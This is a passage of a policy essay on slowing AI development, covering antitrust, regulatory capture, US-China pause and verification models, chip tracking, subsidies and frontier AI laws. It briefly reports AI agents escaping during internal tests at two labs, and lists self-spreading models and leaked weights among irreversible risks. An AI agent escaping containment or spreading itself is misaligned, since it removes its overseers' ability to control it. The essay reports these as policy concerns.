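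Only Congress can create a true exemption, but companies could get more certainty without one. They could describe a plan to the Justice Department, which can state in a *business-review letter* whether it intends to challenge the plan. Such letters and other official guidance don't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so companies that followed the department's advice could still face a case like *Buist*.

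Companies could also slow down without an agreement between them. American courts have long allowed competitors to ask jointly for legislation, even if it would restrict competition, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to this. If Congress imposed a waiting period, each company would be slowing down to obey the law.

Companies can also respond to their rivals' actions, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models, as long as they don't agree with each other on how to respond. But evaluators who revealed each company's progress would have to choose carefully what to publish, since regular reports on rivals' unreleased products could help companies collude.

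### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly criticised the September essay, objecting to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

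Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Large companies may welcome costly rules because small ones find them harder to afford. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualised third-quarter revenue, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 10%.

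Anthropic's proposals avoid the simplest version of this problem. The framework it published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Small companies would be exempt, but a successful challenger would have to meet the full requirements just as it began to threaten the leaders. A waiting period would also hold back the most advanced companies more than others, because they have the most to gain from using their newest models in research.

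Critics have also questioned the independence of the evaluators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, argues that many AI safety organisations share funders with Anthropic and have personal ties to it, so mandatory outside checks would give Anthropic's friends power over its competitors. The article does not show that these ties have influenced any evaluation, and METR's finding about Anthropic's speed did not favour the company. But a law that required evaluators would need independence rules like those proposed for private regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI company Argil, worries more about the officials who would have the power to stop a model, since Amodei's plan does little to keep them honest.

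Other critics fear that the companies would get rules that are too weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warned that the industry might write a mild federal law that prevented states from passing stricter ones. In his November essay, Amodei rejects much of what they feared. He wants companies to remain liable for harm and federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also let the government block a model's training as well as its release.

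thezvi supports those positions but doubts that the required risk reports would have much effect. Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with California law and another that actually guides its decisions, and thezvi expects less careful companies to treat a federal requirement as paperwork too.

A request for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company that wanted to keep out competitors would make it, and so would one that feared a catastrophe but was unwilling to slow down alone. The details of the request are more informative. Anthropic's opposition to limits on liability and on state laws could cost it a great deal, which is hard to explain as regulatory capture. An antitrust exemption would benefit the largest companies whatever their motives, but it is also the part of the plan they need least if Congress sets the pace of AI development itself.

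## Agreements between rival states

A waiting period imposed by Congress would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

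Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, but accept that governments don't yet have the political will for one.

### What a verified halt would involve

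The proposal's central rule limits the size of new training runs. The proposal depends on *verification*, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

| Training compute | Rule | A model in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Pluralis-13B |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | EngGPT2, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ |

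Scher and colleagues put the upper limit on training compute below the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can already download. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They also want to restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken a fixed limit every year.

To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre.

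Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one such cluster poses little threat. But a hundred of these clusters working together could do it in under three weeks if slow internet links did not slow them down. In "The Closing Window", Peter Barnett, who helped write the proposal, suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, make them smaller, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that joint training produces.

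Owners could still use monitored chips to run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish that from training. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do much of the checking. Barnett says such devices must advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand attacks by a state. If countries didn't trust the devices, they could switch their chips off, which a rival's inspectors could easily confirm, but they would lose all the economic benefits of running AI on those chips.

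The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, which could admit others. The coalition would use sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that refused to take part, and would disrupt their AI projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt investors, end the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

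### How governments could lose the option

A government that does not want a halt today may still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett sorts the developments that could remove that option into four categories and judges how reversible each would be.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track; too many factories make new ones | – |
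| Training thresholds | – | Developers train across small clusters; limits on research fail | Better algorithms; new methods that need less training |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; a model spreads by itself |
| Politics | Companies lobby against limits; states refuse inspections; states won't punish cheats | Society comes to depend on AI; war or new rivalries | – |

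The almost irreversible developments all involve knowledge or files, which nobody can take back once others have copied them. Most of the reversible ones are political. Leaders who reject inspections today could accept them next year if an accident frightened them, but they could not make researchers forget a better training method. The current lack of political will is therefore weaker evidence against a future agreement than the steady fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

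The developments also make each other worse. Untracked chips, for example, are more dangerous when developers can train across many small sites. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments might recognise one only after passing it. He recommends acting early, with measures that fall well short of a halt:

- Require new chips to report their location in order to work.
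- Encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.
- Place permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.
- Exchange information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

He describes the drawbacks of such measures as relatively small. That is plausible for exchanging information, but steering customers towards rented chips would give more power to the few companies that own data centres. People who value dispersal as a safeguard would consider that a major drawback.

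### Why a paused leader is caught slowly

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* asks how long two rival countries could sustain a pause. In his model, the follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress = its own research + *δ* × the gap between the countries

The second part is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower's progress slows as the gap narrows, because it has less left to learn.

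Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and both countries advance by 16.7 units a month, so the lead is six months. With the values that fit Gan's assumptions, the follower's own research contributes 3.4 of its monthly units and diffusion contributes the other 13.3. The following simplified example of a halt by the leader assumes that the follower's own research continues at a constant speed.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap remaining | Follower's monthly progress |
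|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

In Gan's model, the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month lead if the leader pauses. This doubling is an assumption, since Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements and chose *δ* to fit them. If they are right, diffusion must account for about 80% of the follower's progress. If catching up still took twelve months, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would close the six-month lead in six months, so a pause is riskier for the leader if Chinese developers depend less on American ones than Gan assumes.

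A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the simple version, the follower would never overtake a leader that kept up about a fifth of its former speed, though the lead would shrink. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, the leader must spend at least about 0.86% of its compute on making AI more capable to stay ahead. The common rule that Gan calculated for three laboratories in one country allowed only 0.06%, so a foreign rival that kept racing would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

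Foreign competition can even make a safety rule dangerous. One rule that Gan tests slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97% when there is one. This is because the leader slows down just when AI is most dangerous and the follower catches up, leaving two countries with very dangerous systems instead of one.

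If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the pause can last longer than twelve months. In Gan's main scenario, pausing together for two years while safety research continues reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. Most of this benefit depends on assuming that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

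### Why the time to respond shrinks

An agreement is safe for a country only if it can respond in time when the other country cheats. The time it has to respond is its *response window*. Gan counts this from the start of the breach, so the country must both discover the breach and act on it within the window. If the leader can restart instantly, its window for responding to a secret advance is the time the follower would need to catch up.

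The window shrinks even if both countries keep the agreement. Gan assumes that they continue to install chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme would work twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. It would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 if it began a year later, and 5.7 if it began two years later.

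A shorter window requires more intensive inspections, and Gan compares their cost with what each country gains from the agreement. He gives each country 2.5 points if both keep the pause and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats and escapes detection gets 3.2 points, but if its rival finds out in time, both race and each gets 1.

If *p* is the chance of detecting cheating in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, so a country does better by cheating only if *p* is below about 32%. Each country gains 1.5 points by avoiding a race, so it will spend no more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, 6.9 months is the shortest time in which 1.5 points of inspections can provide a 32% chance of detection. The time available to detect cheating falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the countries would rather race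 than pay for enough inspections.

| Case | Response time needed | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Both also do the same safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months | Never, because it could catch up in 4.4 |

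The pause in the example lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a state that started cheating could not catch up before the pause ended, so the model no longer applies. In a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's main assumptions, such an agreement would become unsustainable long before it was due to end.

These dates are not forecasts, because the points come from the values Gan assigns to survival and to control over the future, and he says no evidence guides those values. The cost of monitoring is also invented. The dates change a lot if the game uses the risks from his own scenario, in which a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then fear a race too much to restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research would make the threat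 believable after about six months, and cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The 32% detection rate would also worry most governments because, although it makes cheating unprofitable on average, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would lose each country 5.2 points, over three times what it gains from the agreement.

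Gan's example is also pessimistic in assuming that the cheating country can use all its national programme's compute. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, it could use only chips it had hidden. If it had hidden a tenth of its compute, its own research would run at about 32% of the normal speed, and in the simple version it would take over 19 months to catch up instead of 12. The window would also shrink much less if inspectors tracked every new chip, because the secret programme couldn't grow.

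### Secrets, cheating and entrenched leaders

Inspections can reveal more than whether a country is keeping an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can threaten a country's security. An inspector who checks what a military data centre is computing might learn how a weapon works or where to attack it. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his model leaves out this danger.

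Satellite images, power use and sales records would reveal less than on-site inspections but also leave more room for cheating. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Those inspectors mainly had to count weapons. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Chips can be counted, but their number doesn't show what the software running on them can do.

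A state could prepare to cheat by stockpiling chips before an agreement began, and it wouldn't need many. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, in about ten months. Ten thousand chips is 1.5% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Even if a search found 95% of the smuggled chips, enough would remain for three projects of this size.

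The state would also need skilled people to use the chips. Relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, and Barnett thinks rivals might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. This safeguard will weaken as AI does more of the research. Barnett also thinks enforcement might, in extreme cases, require military force, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

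Another objection is that a pause would entrench whoever was ahead when it began. Other countries would have to stop under rules that two governments control. China would have to accept second place for years and trust the United States not to exploit its lead later. Gan's example suggests that such a lead can shorten an agreement. If a race would give the leader 55% of the control over the future instead of 50%, cooperation is possible only until month 10.8. At 60%, the limit falls to month 2.9, because the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat.

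*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why the follower might not believe a leader's promises. It considers a United States with AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Breaking a promise might do the country much less harm once AI had made it far richer and stronger. A later president might have different aims, or the same president might become more aggressive as domination became possible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

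Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work if rivals are unsure whether such power is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest increase in the rivals' confidence might be enough to prevent a war. But a verified halt requires less trust from the follower, since inspectors would check whether the leader was building such a system.

### Talks between the United States and China

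Formal talks have so far been about risks and accidents. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text mentions inspections, counting chips or limits on training.

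The incident channel could be useful without any of these. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who suggests that one country might notify the other when an AI agent broke into computers there. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

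Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

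This is the most specific result so far, but it is weak as an agreement. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A rival would find it very hard to check whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't restrict the training of more capable models.

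Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But at a summit in Shenzhen the same week, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government had also just restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. In Gan's model, such restrictions could help an agreement by lengthening the time China would need to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens that time from 12 months to 13.5. But the restrictions could also convince China that the United States wants to keep it behind, which would make it less willing to admit inspectors.

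### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain wants a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester compact" on AI, which leaders would sign at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists his four principles:

- People should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
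- Developers should disclose risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example through science and medicine.

Burnham based his case partly on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI). The letter warns that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may be inadequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI was expected to propose international technical standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026.

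The principles resemble the first step of Amodei's plan more than the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. They could lead to common tests and incident reports, but they don't limit training or set rules for tracking chips. The leaders' summit is also a year away, which is slow for such a fast-moving technology.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, writes that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. American support is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also reports that AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

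Some people involved in the British discussions therefore want to begin with a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. According to the same account, Burnham is expected to start private talks after the Miami meeting and to avoid a major announcement there. Such a coalition would have little direct authority over frontier developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. It could have some influence through South Korea's memory-chip makers and the Dutch lithography company ASML. But both countries rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be reluctant to use that influence against its wishes.

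## How national governments speed up and slow down AI

A government can change the pace of AI at home without an international agreement. It can speed up AI by paying for research and chip factories, buying AI products, and helping companies get land and electricity. It can slow AI down by fining developers, keeping a model off its market, or refusing to connect a data centre to the grid.

### Research grants and chip subsidies

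Public research money makes the most difference to ideas that companies neglect. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began funding Geoffrey Hinton and others to study neural networks, an approach that most AI researchers had abandoned but that today's language models use. Such grants cost little, but nobody can predict which will pay off, and foreigners can use the results, as Google did after hiring Hinton in 2013.

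Chip factories need far larger sums. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research, much of it for grants to companies that build factories in the United States. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems analyse policy, records that TSMC accepted $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its Arizona factories. Nvidia didn't qualify because it designs chips but doesn't make them. The European Union passed its own Chips Act within thirteen months of the US act, and *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) puts its target at over €43 billion.

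| Programme or spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion | Several years from 2022 |
| EU Chips Act | Over €43 billion, partly private | To 2030 |
| China's third state chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | From 2024 |
| China's state AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | From 2025 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 alone |

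The four public programmes total less than a quarter of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year. Even where public money is concentrated, it covers only part of the investment. TSMC's grant, for example, was about a tenth of what the company then planned to invest in Arizona.

A subsidised TSMC factory in Arizona adds to the world's supply of AI chips only if TSMC would not otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan. If it would have, the subsidy only moved production. The move would still make the United States safer if a war or an earthquake cut off Taiwan, but it would not speed up AI before then.

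### What the subsidies added

In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) estimate that the Act added 110 jobs per affected county by one method and 180 by another, or about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry nationally. One of the methods compared employment in counties with and without a semiconductor industry. The gains began when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, which suggests that companies hired in anticipation. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, one of the researchers concludes that companies were not simply taking money for things they would have done anyway.

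That is good evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about AI. As Erten and colleagues point out, their method measures how affected counties did relative to others. Chips were also scarce worldwide in 2021, so chip-making counties might have grown faster than others even without a subsidy. The number of workers is also a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Erten and colleagues think the Act's effect on investment and learning may matter more in the long run.

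*GPS-Bench* judges that the Act changed the scale and schedule of TSMC's Arizona project, but that the project would have existed anyway. This is an interpretation rather than a statistical estimate, but the dates support it, because TSMC announced the project in May 2020, two years before the Act. In February 2025, by contrast, Intel delayed its first Ohio factory to 2030 or later, despite its grants. The government converted those grants into a stake of about 10% in Intel that August, but according to *GPS-Bench* this did not change when Intel would build.

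Studies of other subsidies show that their effects are easy to overestimate. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) examines an American tax credit that paid extra for renewable energy in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. Investment there rose sharply, but some developers had planned their projects before the credit existed. Accounting for those projects cut the estimated effect by two-thirds, to 11%. If the same proportion applied to chip subsidies, a simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimate three times the true effect.

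### Public computers, purchases and permits

Governments can also supply computing power and data directly. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Its main purpose is to speed up science. It could also help AI developers by giving them hard problems to train on and data they can't buy, but its effect on frontier AI will be hard to separate from the effect of their own spending.

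Other programmes help smaller companies pay for computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds, using a mathematical model, that such a subsidy benefits consumers by more than it costs only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When they are expensive, even subsidised companies improve their products little, so the companies that most need help may benefit least from a subsidy.

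Government purchasing speeds up a technology most when the technology has few other customers. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, and by 1968 their average price had fallen from about $50 to under $3. AI developers already have many customers. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that maximum is just over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

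Faster permits may do more than any of these, at almost no public cost. In the earlier example of a $100 billion investment in servers, a year without electricity raised the income investors needed by a quarter. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer them federal land. But states and local authorities control many other approvals.

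The federal government has also loosened its rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Reporting a run takes little time compared with training a model, so the revocation probably did little to speed up frontier development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has since opposed state laws on frontier AI because it fears they will hold back development. According to the accounting firm KPMG, it is not yet clear whether federal officials will use Executive Order 14365 to challenge the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

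China's "AI Plus" programme concentrates on adoption. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that bureaucracies are good at spreading known technologies, while new ones come from many independent people trying different things. He would therefore expect adoption to suit a centralised state better than invention does. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but Japan then fell behind in software. The Soviet Union built a centrally run rival to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but failed to keep up in computing.

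Frey's evidence about AI itself is out of date. He doubted that larger language models would bring breakthroughs, partly because they had scored only about 5% on a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC. According to the organisation that runs the test, the best models have since solved about 98% of the original version. His historical cases still suggest that a government which backed a single national champion might slow its country's progress at the frontier of AI.

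### Laws on frontier models

Few current laws require a developer to stop anything. The table compares the main laws in force with Texas's pause on grid connections, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it can stop | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A model's access to the EU market | Requests for information |
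| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if they earn over $500 million a year | Nothing directly | No publicly known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing directly | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas's grid pause | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | New connections to the grid | In effect since 3 August 2026 |

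Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties take time and staff, but the EU's AI Act sets no upper limit on training compute.

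The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office asked some of the leading developers about safety, security and outside evaluations in one set of requests, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data in the other. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

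The summer's hacking incidents will be a harder test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests, so the companies may argue that it doesn't apply. The Commission could answer that they failed to assess the risks of their research properly. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already disagree about how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU can regulate what developers sell but has little control over the internal testing during which these accidents happened.

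California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out whom the law covers. Large developers must publish a safety framework every year and, according to KPMG, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. New York can impose penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and California up to $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)), an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

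California had considered a much stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 1047's provisions for yearly independent audits and fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. A developer that spent $500 million on training compute could have been fined up to $50 million for a first violation.

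Supporters of disclosure argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. For this reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect SB 53 to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Amodei supported the state laws on similar grounds, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argues that the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules as well.

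Disclosure alone can also restrain a company slightly. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. But the company can still rewrite those promises if it publishes and explains the change. In February, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### The pause in Texas

The strongest of these restrictions followed complaints from rural Texans that data centres would strain the grid and use too much water, and had little to do with dangerous models. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped approving power for the large ones the same day (National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*). On 21 September Abbott also halted their environmental permits.

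Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November, and by 16 November Texas was issuing permits again. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that the separate pause on grid connections had ended. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and promises to block approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

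Headlines about 1,800 frozen projects overstate the effect because they count connection requests, and companies often request more connections than they will use. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts, over five times the Texas grid's record peak. ERCOT placed only 204 projects, with a combined demand of 66 gigawatts, in its top group.

Even so, Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, cites an estimate that Texas has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. If the pause stopped all of it from 3 August to 19 January, about five and a half months, the country would lose a quarter of its planned progress over that period, equivalent to a national delay of about six weeks.

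The real delay is probably shorter, because construction continued. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that many of the projects under construction have their own power supply. Within days of the September order, the state's environmental agency issued preliminary approvals for three gas-fired plants that would supply data centres. A longer moratorium under Hinojosa would be harder to avoid if it covered permits as well as grid connections.

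### Whether companies can escape by moving

People who doubt that national rules can slow AI often say companies will leave. A company can move its headquarters, computers or sales, and each move gets it out of different rules.

Moving its headquarters does little to help a developer avoid the EU's AI Act, because the law applies to companies with customers in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU also sent requests for information to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). To escape the Act, a developer would have to give up its European customers. If they provided a fifth of its revenue, it would lose almost seven times the maximum fine each year.

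Companies more often delay a release than abandon a market. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to EU residents in July. Europeans waited about ten months longer than Americans for Anthropic's Claude website, and nearly three months longer for OpenAI's video generator Sora. The companies rarely gave a full explanation, but privacy law was probably a larger obstacle than the AI Act, which did not yet apply to such models. These delays slowed the spread of AI to Europe but did not stop the frontier from advancing, because the companies had already trained the models.

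A single country can also make a developer change its product. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. Companies often apply the EU's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the *Brussels effect*. Rules requiring safety tests during development should spread well this way, since every country gets the same trained model. Rules about what a chatbot may say are less likely to spread, because a company can apply them in one country and not in others.

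Computers are easier to move out of a government's reach. Chinese Bitcoin miners shipped their machines abroad, and Chinese AI developers rented chips in Malaysia. Companies that can't build in Texas could look to other states, but they would need new sites and new grid connections, which can take years. After the election Elon Musk called data centres in space an attractive alternative, but his remark was not a plan to leave. It is too early to tell whether the pause has moved much construction elsewhere.

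A friendlier government may also change its policies. In 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas because of a Californian law about schools. SpaceX has since taken over his AI business and now faces a possible moratorium on data centres in Texas.

### Speeding up and slowing down together

Abbott signed a law in 2015 that exempts large data centres from sales tax on their equipment for 20 years. By June 2026 he wanted to end the exemption (Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). At Texas's state rate of 6.25%, a company that buys $10 billion of eligible equipment saves $625 million. For months the state offered companies this exemption to build data centres while refusing to connect them to the grid. Both policies made political sense, because the exemption brought investment and the refusal responded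 to voters who had to live near the data centres.

When different levels of government disagree, the effect depends on which supply is scarcest. Suppose companies can get enough chips to use 10 gigawatts of electricity but can get only 8 gigawatts. A federal subsidy that raises the chip supply to 12 gigawatts' worth would not let them run more computers, but a state pause on permits that cuts electricity to 7 gigawatts would make them run fewer. The federal government could therefore spend billions on chips while a decision in Texas slowed AI down. If chips were scarcer than electricity, the subsidy would help and a short pause might have no effect.

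Governments often justify help for AI as a way to stay ahead of a rival, but the rival can do the same. Suppose one country expects to build a certain system in 60 months and another in 66. If each speeds up its work by 20%, they finish in 50 and 55 months. The leader's advantage shrinks from six months to five, and both countries lose at least ten months to prepare.

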